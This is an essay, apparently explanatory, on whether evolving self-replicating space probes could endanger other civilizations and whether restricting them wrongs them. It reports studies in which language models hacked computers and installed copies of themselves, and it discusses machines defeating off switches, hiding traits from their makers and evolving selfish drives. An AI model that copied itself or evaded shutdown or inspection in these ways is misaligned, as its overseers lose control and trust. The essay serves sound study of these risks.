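# Whether evolving machines could threaten other civilizations, and how that risk weighs against their autonomy

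## The question and its background

A self-replicating machine builds working copies of itself from materials it finds. One that also travels between stars and sends its copies onward is called a Von Neumann probe, after the mathematician John von Neumann, who worked out in the 1940s how a machine could copy itself. Nobody has built such a probe, but engineers and astronomers have discussed the idea for decades, partly because a probe that multiplies would explore a galaxy far more cheaply than a fleet launched from home, and partly because a machine that reproduces might also evolve.

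Suppose a civilization launches one probe at a tenth of the speed of light. It reaches a nearby star, mines an asteroid, builds a few copies and sends them on to do the same. At that speed the lineage (a machine and all its descendants) needs a thousand years to get a hundred light-years from home, plus the time spent mining and building. Eventually one copy carries an uncorrected error in its instructions, or rewrites part of its own program to cope with unforeseen conditions. The change does not prevent further copying, so the descendants inherit it, and other changes follow. Several thousand years after launch, a machine that its makers would hardly recognise reaches an inhabited system and begins to look for raw material.

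The makers, the civilization that built and released the first probe, may be extinct by then. If they are not, the news will take centuries to reach them. The inhabitants never agreed to any of this. The machine may also have become something whose interests matter, and forcing it back to its original design could then wrong it. Should the makers have restricted their machines for the sake of civilizations they had never met, by limiting how often the machines copied themselves, ruling out changes to their programs, or never launching them?

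### Butler and the missing organs

The idea that machines might evolve is almost as old as Darwin's theory. On 13 June 1863, four years after *On the Origin of Species*, a newspaper in Christchurch, New Zealand, printed a letter by Samuel Butler, a young English sheep farmer, under the pseudonym "Cellarius". In the letter, *Darwin Among the Machines*, Butler compared the rapid development of machinery, from the lever to the engines of the largest steamship of the day, with the slow development of animals and plants, and concluded that people were building their own successors. He expected the machines to keep people much as people keep horses and dogs. One reason he expected them to be kind was that they could not reproduce without human help. But he also wrote that people would like nothing better than machines that breed, and so might well end up giving them the reproductive organs they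 lacked. He closed by demanding the immediate destruction of every machine, and added that if this was no longer possible, human servitude had already begun.

It is hard to know how seriously to take Butler. Commentators disagree on whether he meant to support Darwin or to criticise him, according to *Babbage Meets Darwin*, a chapter in a history of self-reproducing machines, and two years after his letter he was describing machines as extensions of the human body. But the letter already contains two parts of the modern argument, that machines are safe while they depend on people and that after some point nobody can stop them. The purpose of a Von Neumann probe's design is to remove that dependence.

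Around 1867 the economist Alfred Marshall, then a young fellow at Cambridge, described how machines might evolve. He imagined a machine that learns by tightening the bands between wheels that turn together, and that makes others like itself. Its descendants would differ slightly by accident, and natural selection would follow because those best suited to their surroundings would find fuel most easily. Marshall thought selection might give such machines sympathy and moral character.

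In *Past Visions of Artificial Futures*, Taylor and Dorin trace the theme of evolving machines through novels and pulp magazines up to the 1950s. When machines do harm in these stories, they mostly harm the people who built them. One exception is A. E. van Vogt's *M 33 in Andromeda* (1943), in which a human crew uses a self-reproducing torpedo factory to defeat an alien intelligence the size of a galaxy, but the factory still does what its builders want. The stories rarely feature a machine that harms strangers for reasons its makers never gave it.

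### Von Neumann's scheme

Von Neumann could describe the reproductive organs of a machine, which Butler had been unable to do. He started from a puzzle. A machine tool is more complicated than the things it makes, since it has to contain a description of the product as well as rules for assembling it. So one would expect machines that build machines to produce simpler and simpler offspring. Yet living things produce offspring as complicated as themselves, and over long periods more complicated ones.

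He gave his answer in a lecture of 1948, *The General and Logical Theory of Automata*. The machine floats in a reservoir of loose elementary parts, of about a dozen kinds, and consists of the following:

- a constructor, A, which reads a description of any machine and builds that machine from the loose parts;
- a copier, B, which duplicates any description without interpreting it;
- a controller, C, which switches the other two on in the right order;
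- a stored description.

Call the first three together D, so that D = A + B + C. With a description of some other machine inserted, D builds that other machine. Now insert I(D), the description of D itself. The controller has A read I(D) and build a new D. It then has B copy I(D), places the copy inside the new D, and cuts the result loose:

D + I(D) → [D + I(D)] + [D + I(D)]

In von Neumann's scheme, the constructor follows the description and the copier duplicates it, so the description only has to cover D, not itself. If a machine needed a description of everything inside it, that description would have to contain a description of itself, which would have to contain another, and so on without end. Von Neumann compared the description to a gene, and the copying to the duplication of genetic material in a living cell.

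The scheme also allows for mutation, which von Neumann treated more fully in lectures he gave in 1949, published in 1966 in *Theory of Self-Reproducing Automata*. If the description also covers an extra device F, such as a drill, every machine builds F along with its copy of D. A random change to one element of A, B or C usually stops the machine from reproducing. A change to the passages of the description that cover A, B or C is likely to make the offspring sterile. But if the change is in the passage for F, the offspring has a modified drill, reproduces as well as its parent did, and passes the modification on. Von Neumann included the capacity for heritable mutation in his definition of a self-reproducing machine to exclude growing crystals, which also make more of themselves. He wanted machines to change across generations because he hoped to arrive at automata too complicated for anyone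 to design by hand.

He also conjectured that a machine needs some minimum number of parts, which he guessed to be in the millions, to build others as complicated as itself or more so. Machines with fewer parts could only build simpler ones.

Von Neumann's result is one in logic, and it shows less about hardware than its fame suggests. He set aside fuel and energy, and assumed that the parts were already made and available. *From Idea to Reality*, another chapter of the same history, points out that the design cannot repair itself. The only version he worked out in detail runs on a grid of cells, each with 29 possible states, and needs roughly 200,000 cells for a single machine and its description. A computer first ran it, in simplified form, in 1995. He claimed to have settled whether automata can copy themselves, but he thought the question of whether they can evolve into more efficient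 ones was too vague to answer until somebody defined "efficient".

Software was evolving as early as 1953, when Nils Aall Barricelli, a visitor to von Neumann's group at Princeton, used its computer to run a world of numbers that copied themselves into neighbouring squares and sometimes mutated. Once he changed the rules so that a number could copy itself only with the help of another number nearby, cooperating clusters formed, parasites appeared, and one dominant type succeeded another over thousands of generations. When he set evolved types against each other, he found evolution had improved their ability to survive. But Barricelli started with elements that could already reproduce, whereas a probe-builder would have to engineer that ability out of metal and rock.

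### The NASA study of 1980

In 1980 Robert Freitas published the first quantitative engineering analysis of a self-replicating starship. His probe would deliver a seed factory of about 443 tons to a distant system, where the factory would spend 500 years multiplying its own capacity before it built new probes. That summer NASA convened a study on automation in space, and one of its teams examined self-replicating factories, chiefly for the Moon. The team, whose report came out in 1982, wanted NASA to start work at once, but it also considered at some length how the machines might escape control.

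The team expected simple measures to be enough for large factories. A counter in the instructions could end replication after a fixed number of generations, and a radio signal from Earth could cut the main power. Machines of between a hundred and ten thousand kilograms worried the team more, because a large population of them might outpace any human attempt to stop it. The suggestions for these machines were more exotic, such as predator machines that take other machines apart, or machines that become infertile when crowded.

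A machine that can reproduce in surroundings nobody has prepared for it can probably also reprogram itself to get around a rule. Even if the rule is built into hardware, a machine that repairs itself can rewire itself. Leaving the rule out of the machine's stored description would not help either, because Richard Laing had shown in the 1970s that a machine could in principle reproduce by inspecting its own body, with almost no prior description. The team therefore asked how simple a machine could be and still find and disable an off switch inside it. It named four abilities that such a machine would need: forming new concepts, inspecting itself, writing its own programs, and rebuilding its own hardware. A machine without any one of them probably could not evade a shutdown, but the team left open whether all four together are enough. It concluded that nobody could guarantee the good behaviour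 of an intelligent replicating machine, any more than that of a person. It expected machines to learn right from wrong and to stick to it better than people do, but gave no argument for this.

The team reasoned about evolution by analogy with animal behaviour. If one machine neglects its work and puts all its resources into copying itself, its descendants soon outnumber the rest. If another happens to repair machines like itself and dismantle all others, that habit spreads too, though nobody programmed it. It then becomes useful for machines to show signs of kinship, and later to fake them. Under the right conditions, machines might also come to help unrelated machines that help them in return. The team ran no experiment to test these analogies. It did note, in partial support of them, that a machine's behaviour is contained in a program it can pass on, whereas biologists argue over how far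 genes determine what an animal does.

The team then turned to ethics. It suggested that if machines became this sophisticated, people might no longer have the right to command them and ought to set them free. It asked whether an intelligent robot would be a slave, and whether a replicating machine would be entitled to use the matter of another solar system. At about the same time, Frank Tipler and Carl Sagan were starting to argue over why no probe had ever appeared in ours.

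### What exists today

Many of the abilities that the NASA team feared in a single machine now exist separately. Some software improves itself, some AI agents act alone for long stretches, and programs that reproduce and evolve are an established research field. Physical replicators are much less developed. *Self-Reproducing Machines*, the opening chapter of the same history, puts most work on self-replicating manufacturing systems at the stage of concepts and prototypes. A near-term probe design that Olivia Borgue and Andreas Hein published in 2021 would reproduce about 70% of its own mass but bring its microchips and solar cells from Earth, so the lineage would end when the supply ran out. No self-sufficient replicating machine operates in space, and nobody knows of another civilization, so no case of such a threat has been observed.

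### Two senses of autonomy

Two senses of "autonomy" matter here. Operational autonomy is the ability to act without instruction or supervision. A Von Neumann probe needs a great deal of it, since at ten light-years from home it would have to wait twenty years for its makers to answer a question. Autonomy in the moral sense is a claim not to be controlled, altered or held back by others.

Operational autonomy and a claim to autonomy can each occur without the other. An autopilot flies an aircraft unaided, but nobody wrongs it by switching it off. A patient under anaesthetic cannot do anything, but her surgeon still may not operate on her however he likes. So even if the machines are autonomous in the operational sense, it does not follow that anyone should leave them alone. Their operational autonomy is a large part of what makes them dangerous, while a claim to autonomy, if they have one,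 is a reason not to restrict them despite the danger.

The NASA team came close to confusing operational autonomy with a moral claim to autonomy when it moved from machines' sophisticated behaviour to their emancipation. By its own account, selection could produce favouritism towards kin, deceit and mutual help in machines that experience nothing. George Eliot had distinguished complex behaviour from consciousness a century earlier, in 1879, when she imagined machines that repair and reproduce themselves, outlast humanity and carry on activities as intricate as human language, with "no consciousness there even to enjoy the silence". Her machines have full operational autonomy, but they have no moral claim to autonomy if only conscious beings can be moral patients, beings whose interests count for their own sake.

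### The argument for restriction

The case for restricting evolving machines comes down to six premises:

1. Machines that copy or rewrite themselves can come to differ from their design.
2. Some of them would then have independent goals, that is, aims their makers neither gave them nor would endorse.
3. Some of those goals would harm those they meet.
4. There are others to meet, within reach.
5. The makers could not reliably stop the machines.
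6. The machines' claim to develop freely does not outweigh the danger.

The argument depends on all six premises. If the galaxy is otherwise empty, for example, there is nobody to protect, however badly the machines behave. Someone who gives each of the first five premises an 80% chance, assuming the ones before it are true, should put only about a 33% chance on all five together (0.8 to the fifth power). But the argument requires only that *some* lineages go wrong, and a galaxy could hold millions of them. A chance well below 33% might also be enough to justify restriction, because a whole civilization is at stake.

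The premises also leave out the danger that a machine can do terrible things while following its orders exactly. The NASA team gave the example of a literal-minded driver who, told to take a bulldozer into a parking lot, does so even if the lot is full of cars. A probe that copied itself perfectly and had no goals of its own could dismantle an inhabited moon because nobody had told it not to. Preventing evolution would not remove this danger, and it would also rule out good changes, such as the sympathy that Marshall hoped selection might produce.

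The premises are also connected. A probe that must maintain itself for centuries without help needs to inspect itself, rewrite its programs and rebuild its hardware, which are three of the four abilities the NASA team lists for defeating an off switch. These abilities also let a machine depart from its design. Removing them makes the probe safer but less likely to survive the trip. The fourth ability, forming new concepts, also bears on the moral premise, because the more a machine understands, the harder it is to dismiss the idea that it has a claim of its own.

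## What it takes for a machine to evolve, and whether design can prevent it

The first premise is that machines which copy or rewrite themselves can come to differ from their design. Evolution is one way this could happen, and its definition fits metal as well as flesh. A population evolves when it meets three conditions:

- variation: its members differ from one another;
- heredity: a copy resembles the machine that made it, including whatever sets that machine apart from the rest;
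- unequal success in copying: some variants leave more copies than others.

Freitas and Merkle (2004) point out in *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines* that if copying is exact, selection can still favour one existing type over another, but no new types appear.

Computer programs can meet all three conditions. In Tierra, a system that the ecologist Tom Ray made popular in the early 1990s, programs compete for memory and processor time, and a little noise in the copying makes some offspring differ from their parents. Ray saw programs evolve that copied themselves faster. Parasites also appeared, as they had in Barricelli's experiments. These were short programs that used their neighbours' code to copy themselves. According to *More Recent Developments*, another chapter of the history of self-reproducing machines, every artificial system of this kind has so far settled down after an initial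 burst of novelty, and physical replicators are far from evolving to any significant degree.

A machine does not have to build its whole body in order to evolve. NASA's *Advanced Automation for Space Missions* (1982) describes a hypothetical robot that reproduces by putting a fuse into an otherwise finished robot. Suppose such a robot works on a factory's assembly line, and a fault makes it load its own program, fault included, into every robot it completes. Each of those robots then does the same to others. The faulty program spreads through the factory like a virus in a host, using machinery it did not build, while the factory's blueprints stay correct. It differs from the standard program, passes the difference on, and leaves more copies than the standard program does. The NASA study lists software "viruses" among the possible threats to a lunar factory and leaves open how to detect them.

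Machines also change without evolving. A probe may learn to avoid loose gravel, but it won't pass that lesson on unless the lesson gets into the instructions for the next copy. If the makers radio an upgrade to a thousand probes, they have chosen the change themselves. Wear and radiation also make machines differ, but their copies do not inherit most of these differences.

Self-modification, a machine's deliberate change to its own program or body, requires neither copying nor copying errors, but it can contribute to evolution. If a machine writes the change into the description it passes to its descendants, they inherit the change, and selection acts on it like any other variation. In 1991 Doyne Farmer and Alletta Belin compared this to Lamarck's theory, in which offspring inherit what their parents acquired during life, and they expected it to speed up the evolution of artificial organisms.

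### Can AI systems copy themselves?

Tierra's programs run in an environment built for them. Researchers have recently tested whether language models can copy themselves on ordinary computers. These models are AI programs trained on text, and they can also operate a computer if someone gives them the tools. A model consists mainly of its weights, a very large file of learned numbers. To copy itself, it has to get that file onto another machine and run it there.

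Air, Volkov and colleagues (2026), in *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate*, tested the whole sequence by instructing each model to break into a second computer, install a working copy of a model there and start it. Qwen3.6-27B, a fairly small model whose weights anyone can download, succeeded in 33% of the runs in which it did not refuse. Claude Opus 4.6 reached 81%, against 6% for a version released nine months earlier. The Claude models have no access to their own weights, so they copied a Qwen model instead. In another test, the researchers gave Qwen3.6-27B one prompt on one machine, and its copies spread through three more, each copy attacking the next target. The chain covered three continents and took 2 hours and 41 minutes before the researchers stopped it.

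The test conditions favoured the models. The researchers built the targets themselves, gave each a single simple weakness and no defences, put them on hardware powerful enough to run the copy, and told the models where to find them. The percentages exclude refusals, which makes a considerable difference for some models. A larger Qwen model refused in 77 of 124 runs and succeeded in 9, which is 19% of the runs it attempted but 7% of all runs.

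*Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026), a review from October, rates the evidence on autonomous replication as speculative and conflicting. Pan and colleagues (2025) got a model to copy itself, which the review counts as weak evidence that AI systems could replicate on their own. Black and colleagues (2025) tested the component skills one at a time, and the review counts their results as weak evidence against that ability. No system in either study kept replicating without help through realistic obstacles, such as acquiring computers and evading detection. Air and colleagues went further by producing a chain of copies, but the copies did not have to overcome those obstacles. In *SOCK*, Raizada, Chavarria and colleagues (2025) set a stricter standard, under which a model must also be able to persist and to replicate in different computing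 environments. The models they tested had trouble retaining context and making decisions as a group.

*Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025) describes a way to test whether a model would copy itself without being told to. An agent runs a service on a cluster of computers, the load rises, and nothing in its task mentions replication. Air and colleagues report that when Zhang and colleagues ran tests of this kind in 2025, more than half of the models tried to replicate. This is only limited evidence of a drive to reproduce, since a human operator would often start more copies of an overloaded service too. The UK's AI Security Institute saw no spontaneous attempts in its own evaluations, even as the measured ability to replicate rose from 5% to 60% between 2023 and 2025.

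So far these systems multiply without evolving. The copies run on the same weights as the original. Their file locations and startup scripts varied in the experiments by Air and colleagues, but nobody has shown that later copies inherit such differences or spread better because of them. The larger Qwen model's success rate fell from 19% to 9% to 6% over three successive stages, but the targets also changed from stage to stage, so the decline isn't clear evidence that the copies degraded.

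### Copying fidelity

How often would a probe's copies differ from the original? Suppose the instructions are L bits long, and the copier gets each bit wrong with probability R, independently of the others. It copies one bit correctly with probability 1 − R, and all L of them with probability (1 − R) multiplied by itself L times. For small R this is very close to an exponential:

F = (1 − R)^L ≈ exp(−RL)

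F is the copying fidelity, the probability that a copy carries the original's instructions without an uncorrected error. The product RL is the average number of errors per copy.

A machine with a little over a gigabyte of instructions has an L of 10¹⁰ bits. *To Evolve or Not to Evolve?* (Ellery and Eiben, 2019) calls an R of 10⁻¹⁵ desirable for a self-replicating machine. With these values, RL is 10⁻⁵, so about one copy in 100,000 contains an error. Ellery, a space engineer, has been developing a replicator that would build infrastructure on the Moon. Each machine would build two more, tripling the population every generation, so 13 generations would yield about two million machines. About 20 of them would carry altered instructions. In a fleet of 10¹¹ probes, roughly one for each star in the galaxy by a low estimate, a million would carry them.

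| Error rate per bit (R) | Average errors per copy (RL) | Altered copies in 2 million | Altered copies in 10¹¹ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10⁻⁹ | 10 | nearly all | nearly all |
| 10⁻¹² | 0.01 | about 20,000 | about a billion |
| 10⁻¹⁵ | 0.00001 | about 20 | about a million |
| 10⁻²¹ | 10⁻¹¹ | almost certainly none | about 1 |

The makers would need an error rate below 10⁻²¹ to expect fewer than one altered copy in 10¹¹. Ellery and Eiben say that space systems routinely achieve 10⁻⁹. They justify the figure of 10⁻¹⁵ by allowing for a population of a million machines. They note that the right rate depends on the length of the instructions, but their calculation doesn't include that length.

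The table also includes only new errors. If altered machines reproduce like the rest, their descendants carry the alteration too. A fleet that grows to 10¹¹ by doubling, with every parent surviving, needs about 37 doublings, and the average probe at the end is about 18 copyings away from the first one. So about 18 million probes would carry some inherited change. Damage to the stored instructions during flights lasting centuries would add to this.

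### From an altered copy to a dangerous one

Most of these machines would either be sterile, as von Neumann expected, or work as before. Freitas and Merkle, drawing on comments by Eliezer Yudkowsky, give a reason to think that designed machines are especially fragile. Every living thing descends from a long line of ancestors that survived small random changes, so organisms have a structure that tolerates such changes and can improve through them, a property called evolvability. An engineer can reason straight to a design, so nothing guarantees that the designs one small error away will work at all.

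An altered copy would be dangerous only if it could still reproduce and its changed behavior hurt someone. If one altered copy in a thousand could still reproduce, and one in a thousand of those did harm, the million altered probes would include one harmful machine. Nobody has measured either fraction, and both guesses could be wrong by many orders of magnitude.

But a single machine can start a lineage. If an altered probe copies itself 10% faster than the others, its descendants double in number 110 times while the others double 100 times. Their population then grows about a thousand times more than the others', provided raw material does not run out. A variant without this advantage could still survive and change again later.

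An interstellar probe would also be poorly suited to a design that cannot evolve. Freitas and Merkle list features that make replicators more evolvable, including the ability to learn from the surroundings and a habitat split into separate parts, so that builders of molecular factories can leave them out. But a galaxy is a highly divided habitat, and a probe that cannot learn may not last long in it. They also quote Yudkowsky's view that all evolvability comes from tolerance of errors, which a machine needs if it is to run for centuries without outside repair.

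Machines could inherit some changes even if their instructions were copied perfectly. Chris Phoenix, whom Freitas and Merkle also cite, imagined a robot arm with a construction error that makes it build other arms with the same error. Checking the instructions would not catch this, so the makers would also have to check the machines' bodies.

### Safeguards for a replicator on the Moon

Ellery and Eiben proposed several layers of defence for the lunar machine, modelled on how a navy protects its ships with successive rings of aircraft, missiles and guns. Their machine would stay within three days' flight of Earth, and some of the layers depend on that.

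The simplest error-correcting code stores three copies of the data and takes a majority vote on each bit. If each stored bit is wrong with probability p, the vote fails only when at least two of the three copies are wrong, with a probability of about 3p². Ellery and Eiben suggest five copies, after the five computers aboard the Space Shuttle, which lowers the probability to about 10p³. If p is the routine 10⁻⁹, five copies would in theory reduce the error rate to 10⁻²⁶, far lower than even the galactic fleet requires.

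Other codes correct errors with less memory. The Reed–Solomon code recommended for spacecraft telemetry adds 32 check symbols to every 223 symbols of data and can repair up to 16 wrong symbols anywhere in the block, even when a burst of damage hits neighbouring bits. Designers can nest one code inside another to reach any error rate they choose, and the resources needed grow only linearly while the error rate falls exponentially. Freitas and Merkle also describe adding a checksum, which takes fewer resources. This is a number computed from the instructions that changes when they do, and the machine stops building if the number is wrong.

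Error-correcting codes work as well at another star as on the Moon, because the machine can run them without outside help. But the figure of 10⁻²⁶ assumes that the five copies fail independently and that the voting circuit never fails. If a machine builds a fault in its voting circuit into its offspring, a whole branch of the lineage could lose the protection. At error rates this low, such shared faults probably matter far more than random bit errors.

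Normal human cells stop dividing after 40 to 60 divisions because the caps at the ends of their chromosomes get shorter each time. Ellery has since designed a similar limit on generations for machines, which he explained in Universe Today's *Before we Develop Self-Replicating Machines to Explore the Universe*. The instructions sit in a row of memory cells, with blank cells in front. Each time the machine is copied, the copier starts one cell further along, so every generation loses one blank cell. Once the blanks are gone, each new copy loses part of the instructions.

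A cap on generations limits the size of the population, the time in which errors can accumulate, and the range of the probes. At ten light-years per generation, a lineage with the Moon project's 13 generations would end 130 light-years from home. Crossing the galaxy would take thousands of generations, and a cap that high would not control the population, since 37 doublings are enough for 10¹¹ machines. The cap needs no supervision, but an error that lengthens the tail would be among the first changes selection favoured, because the machines that carried it would go on copying after the others had stopped. Ellery and Eiben therefore want several voting copies of the counter, which makes the cap depend on the error correction it was supposed to back up.

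**Fixed neural weights.** The lunar machine's controller would be an analogue neural network printed as hardware. Its makers would train the connections beforehand, and the machine could not alter them. It therefore could not learn, which would remove much of its capacity to modify itself. So far the researchers have shown the design working with two artificial neurons that steer a small robot around obstacles on a desktop. They admit that each printed circuit comes out slightly different and needs some adjustment, which conflicts with their aim of prohibiting adjustment. The restriction would hold anywhere in the galaxy, but the further a probe travels, the more likely it is to meet something its makers did not train it for.

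**Receive-only communication.** The machines could receive orders but not transmit to one another. This would stop them from pooling their computing power, and stop one machine's altered program from spreading by radio to machines that are not its offspring, as genes sometimes pass between species of bacteria. On the Moon, the drawback is poorer coordination. An exploring probe, however, has to transmit something home to be useful, and a transmitter that can reach home can also reach a neighbouring probe. Receivers are also a risk because they could pick up false signals from outside, which worried the NASA team.

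Two kill switches would work by withholding materials the machine needs. In the first, Earth would supply sodium and chlorine as salt and could stop shipments. The Moon has very little of either element, and the machine needs both to make magnets, sensors and silicone plastics. The second is a central depot on the Moon that would control the tungsten, nickel, cobalt and selenium from asteroid impacts. Unlike the other safeguards, these switches do not depend on what the machine's program contains. A machine that had completely rewritten itself would still need magnets, though a clever one might find a substitute.

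Controlling the machines by withholding a vital material requires a supply line, which becomes a bottleneck as the population grows. Ellery and Eiben concede that the salt switch would not work on Mars, and at another star nobody would be there to withhold anything. The makers could instead send each lineage out with a fixed stock of some vital part, like the microchips in Borgue and Hein's probe design, but exploration would end when the stock ran out.

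**Central manufacture.** The last measure is to remove self-replication and have a single factory build every machine. In EvoSphere, a scheme of Eiben's, robots' designs can mix and vary freely, but only one "birth clinic" can turn a design into a body. Shutting the clinic stops evolution at once, although the robots already built keep working. Ellery and Eiben do not consider this practical for the Moon because it gives up exponential growth, the reason for wanting replicators. It makes even less sense between stars, because each star system would need its own factory, and having probes build those factories would bring back self-replication.

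### Machines without blueprints, and blueprints that break

A more radical way to prevent evolution is Merkle's broadcast architecture, in which the replicating machines carry no blueprint and a central station sends them every instruction. Freitas and Merkle compare this to a cell, where ribosomes build proteins from messages sent by the nucleus and stop when the messages stop. Such a machine has no stored description in which an error could persist, and switching off the transmitter ends replication everywhere at once.

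Between stars, the transmitter would have to send every step of the work across light-years, and a machine that met an unexpected problem would have to wait decades for new instructions. The makers could put a transmitter in each system, but if the station travels with the probes and they copy it, they are still carrying and copying their blueprint. Leaving out the blueprint also would not stop a machine that can work out its own construction by inspecting itself, which Laing showed to be possible in principle.

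Alternatively, the makers could accept that errors will occur and make sure that each one is fatal. Some evidence suggests that this is possible. Avida is a platform, similar to Tierra, for studying evolving programs. Ellery and Eiben report that LaBar and colleagues used it in 2015 and found that a program can copy itself but be unable to evolve, if every possible mutation stops it from copying. Ellery and Eiben suggest that engineers might design physical replicators the same way.

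A probe's instructions would be much harder to test than Avida's short programs. Every single change to a short program can be tested, but instructions of 10¹⁰ bits allow 10¹⁰ single changes, each requiring a simulated probe, and about 5 × 10¹⁹ pairs of changes. A machine designed so that errors are fatal would also die of small injuries. Combining error-correcting codes with this brittleness would help, because the codes would repair almost every error and brittleness would eliminate the few machines with errors that slipped through. But if the codes failed and errors became common, selection would start to work against brittleness. Avida experiments by Wilke and colleagues in 2001 showed that at high mutation rates, programs that tolerate mutations outcompete programs that copy themselves faster.

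### Machines that redesign themselves

The most serious objection to relying on error correction is that it guards only against accidents, and a machine might change itself on purpose. An error-correcting code preserves whatever instructions the machine passes on, including any it has rewritten, and the machine can compute a new checksum for them. Even if the makers give the approved instructions a cryptographic signature that no machine can forge, a machine that builds its own offspring can leave out the part that checks the signature.

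Organisms have some protection here that machines lack. An animal's brain learns throughout its life, but it cannot directly write what it learns into the animal's DNA. In NASA's comparison, a replicating machine's intelligence can read and update its own "genetic" memory. The team regarded this as normal and even useful. It expected offspring to differ from their parents when they had to work in different surroundings, and it expected the main program to grow from one generation to the next.

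The makers could try to build the missing barrier by letting a probe revise its working programs while keeping the master description in memory that it can read but not write. This would probably hold against a simple machine, but one with the four abilities the NASA team listed for defeating an off switch could build a second memory and copy from that instead.

Of the safeguards above, fixed weights come closest to meeting the objection, because they keep the machine too limited to redesign itself. But Ellery wrote in *Technosignatures of Self-Replicating Probes in the Solar System* (2025) that interstellar probes need artificial intelligence to work effectively. He wants that intelligence constrained to do no harm, making it "an ethical AI". If a probe must be intelligent enough to redesign itself, its makers have to rely on its goals to guide how it uses that ability. Some software agents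 already rewrite their own code, so the problem is not limited to distant probes.

### Would errors destroy the lineage first?

Designers may not need to prevent self-replicating probes from evolving. Kowald argued in 2015 that errors would accumulate from copy to copy until the whole lineage failed, and that this "error catastrophe" could explain why no probe has been found in the asteroid belt. If so, such probes would be less of a threat to civilizations in their path.

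The fidelity formula shows when it would happen. Suppose each machine builds n copies before it wears out. On average, nF of them are correct, so the unaltered line grows only if nF is greater than 1, which requires RL to be smaller than the natural logarithm of n. With two copies per machine and 10¹⁰ bits, R must stay below about 7 × 10⁻¹¹. If R is 10⁻⁹, the average copy contains ten errors, fewer than one in 20,000 is correct, and the original design disappears almost at once. If R is 10⁻¹⁵, the lineage is safe because R is nearly 70,000 times smaller than the limit.

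Ellery replies to Kowald that error correction gives the machines "genetic integrity", so errors don't build up to a catastrophe. The arithmetic supports this for the instructions. His case is less clear for the hardware, where he relies on precise measurement and calibration, because the measuring instruments are also copies of copies. He adds that a population keeps expanding as long as its machines replicate faster than they fail.

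Life has lasted for billions of years despite copying errors, partly because selection removes the worst copies. Human DNA picks up about one error per hundred million letters copied, or many errors each time its billions of letters are copied. A lineage of probes might also escape error catastrophe through selection, but it would then be evolving.

### How much control is enough

Ellery's confidence in 2025 is hard to reconcile with what he and Eiben wrote in 2019. They thought then that some evolutionary divergence in a growing population of replicators appeared inevitable, and one of their interpretations of their own scheme was that it slows evolution without stopping it. They were also sceptical of letting the machines learn and evolve within limits, with a built-in standard of success to steer evolution in a chosen direction. They thought "partial control is more dangerous than no control"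 because it creates an illusion of control.

Taken literally, the warning is too strong, because codes that reduce the number of altered machines from nearly two million to 20 also reduce the danger. It makes more sense as a claim about the makers, who might trust the safeguards and launch a fleet they would otherwise have kept at home.

The later paper cites the earlier one to support the claim that codes and generation caps can prevent divergence. Part of the explanation may be that Ellery was addressing a different question in 2025. He wanted to show that probes could spread through the galaxy, because he thinks their apparent absence needs explaining. That only requires most copies to work. He also thought that genetic integrity would be essential to avoid an arms race between predator and prey probes. But protecting other civilizations is a much harder standard to meet, since a single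 faulty copy that still works could endanger them. With an error rate of 10⁻¹⁵, a fleet of 10¹¹ probes would be in no danger of error catastrophe but would still contain a million machines with new errors in their instructions.

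## Whether evolving machines would come to have goals of their own

Most of those million machines would behave like the rest of the fleet. An error in the instructions might move a bolt by a millimetre or delay a radio report by a second. The case for restriction needs more than that, because its second premise is that some altered machines would have independent goals. In fiction this tends to happen when a machine "becomes self-aware", a phrase that runs together four different things:

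- a self-model: the machine represents itself as a distinct thing, for example by keeping track of its own fuel, position and faults;
- conscious experience: being the machine feels like something;
- goal-directed behaviour: the machine chooses actions for their expected results, and tries another way when one fails;
- goals its makers would reject.

Strictly, self-awareness means only having a model of oneself, which may or may not come with experience. A robot arm that stores a diagram of its own joints has a simple self-model, and few people think it feels anything. A chess program pursues checkmate persistently, but the philosophers Boudry and Friederich note in *The Selfish Machine?* that it has no conception of what it is or how people trained it. Its goal is also the one its makers wanted it to have.

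A virus can kill its host even though it has no self-model, no plans and presumably no experience. Hendrycks (2023), in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, gives the example of the lancet liver fluke, a parasite that makes an ant climb to the top of a blade of grass, where a grazing animal eats the ant and the fluke with it. The fluke does not have to intend any of this, because the behavior spread through flukes with this effect on ants leaving more offspring.

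A machine can become dangerous without acquiring a new goal. Suppose a probe is programmed to mine any body that contains enough metal, unless the body shows signs of life. If a copying error disables the exception, the probe and its descendants will dismantle inhabited moons. Such an error is also much more likely than a new goal, because one wrong bit can disable a check, whereas a goal that guides behaviour sensibly in many situations would probably take many changes that happen to fit together.

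The second premise is therefore stronger than it needs to be, since machines could be dangerous without having goals of their own. Goals still matter because they affect how a machine responds to resistance. If the moon's inhabitants jam the mining probe's metal detector, a mindless probe may wander off, while a goal-directed one looks for another way to find metal.

### What self-awareness would add

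A machine with a self-model can include itself in its plans. It can work out that it should repair its shielding before a long flight, or that its makers will send a shutdown command if its reports look odd. A machine that can foresee the shutdown command can also deliberately conceal things to avoid it. Boudry and Friederich expect AI developers to build systems with this kind of understanding, called situational awareness, because such systems will be more powerful. They accept that a selfish machine could then work out which traits its makers select for and hide the others.

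A weaker form of concealment doesn't require self-awareness. As Boudry remarks in *What Does AI Want?*, a moth whose wings mimic something else deceives its predators without knowing what it is doing. But a machine that can plan could invent a new deception for each inspector, while the moth has only one, which took many generations to evolve.

Bargaining depends more on self-awareness. A machine cannot make a promise or a threat unless it can represent its own future conduct and what others believe about it. A civilization could not negotiate with a virus, but it could offer a self-aware probe a dead asteroid belt in return for leaving its planet alone. Self-awareness also lets a machine restrain itself. The probe that lost its exception for living worlds might compare its conduct with what it knows of its mission, notice the missing check, and stop. Whether it would stop depends on its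 goals, since a hostile machine could use the same self-awareness to avoid being caught.

Boudry distinguishes the drives of evolved creatures, which persist across situations and are tied to self-preservation, from the narrow targets of programs, which depend on context and involve no concern for self. He thinks today's AI systems have only narrow targets, and that greater intelligence alone would not turn these into drives. There are two arguments that machines could nevertheless end up pursuing their own survival and spread. One relies on selection over many generations, while the other, instrumental convergence, would apply even to the first machine built.

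### The selection argument

Hendrycks was writing about AI on Earth, where companies and armies copy whichever systems work best. He argues that natural selection may become a dominant force in AI development, and that natural selection tends to produce selfish behaviour. By "selfish" he means behaviour that spreads a system's own information at the expense of others, with or without any intention. Applied to replicating probes, the argument runs as follows:

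1. The machines differ, pass on their differences, and leave unequal numbers of copies.
2. Machines that put more of their resources into copying, and observe fewer constraints, leave more copies.
3. Nobody removes or repairs those machines fast enough to cancel their advantage.
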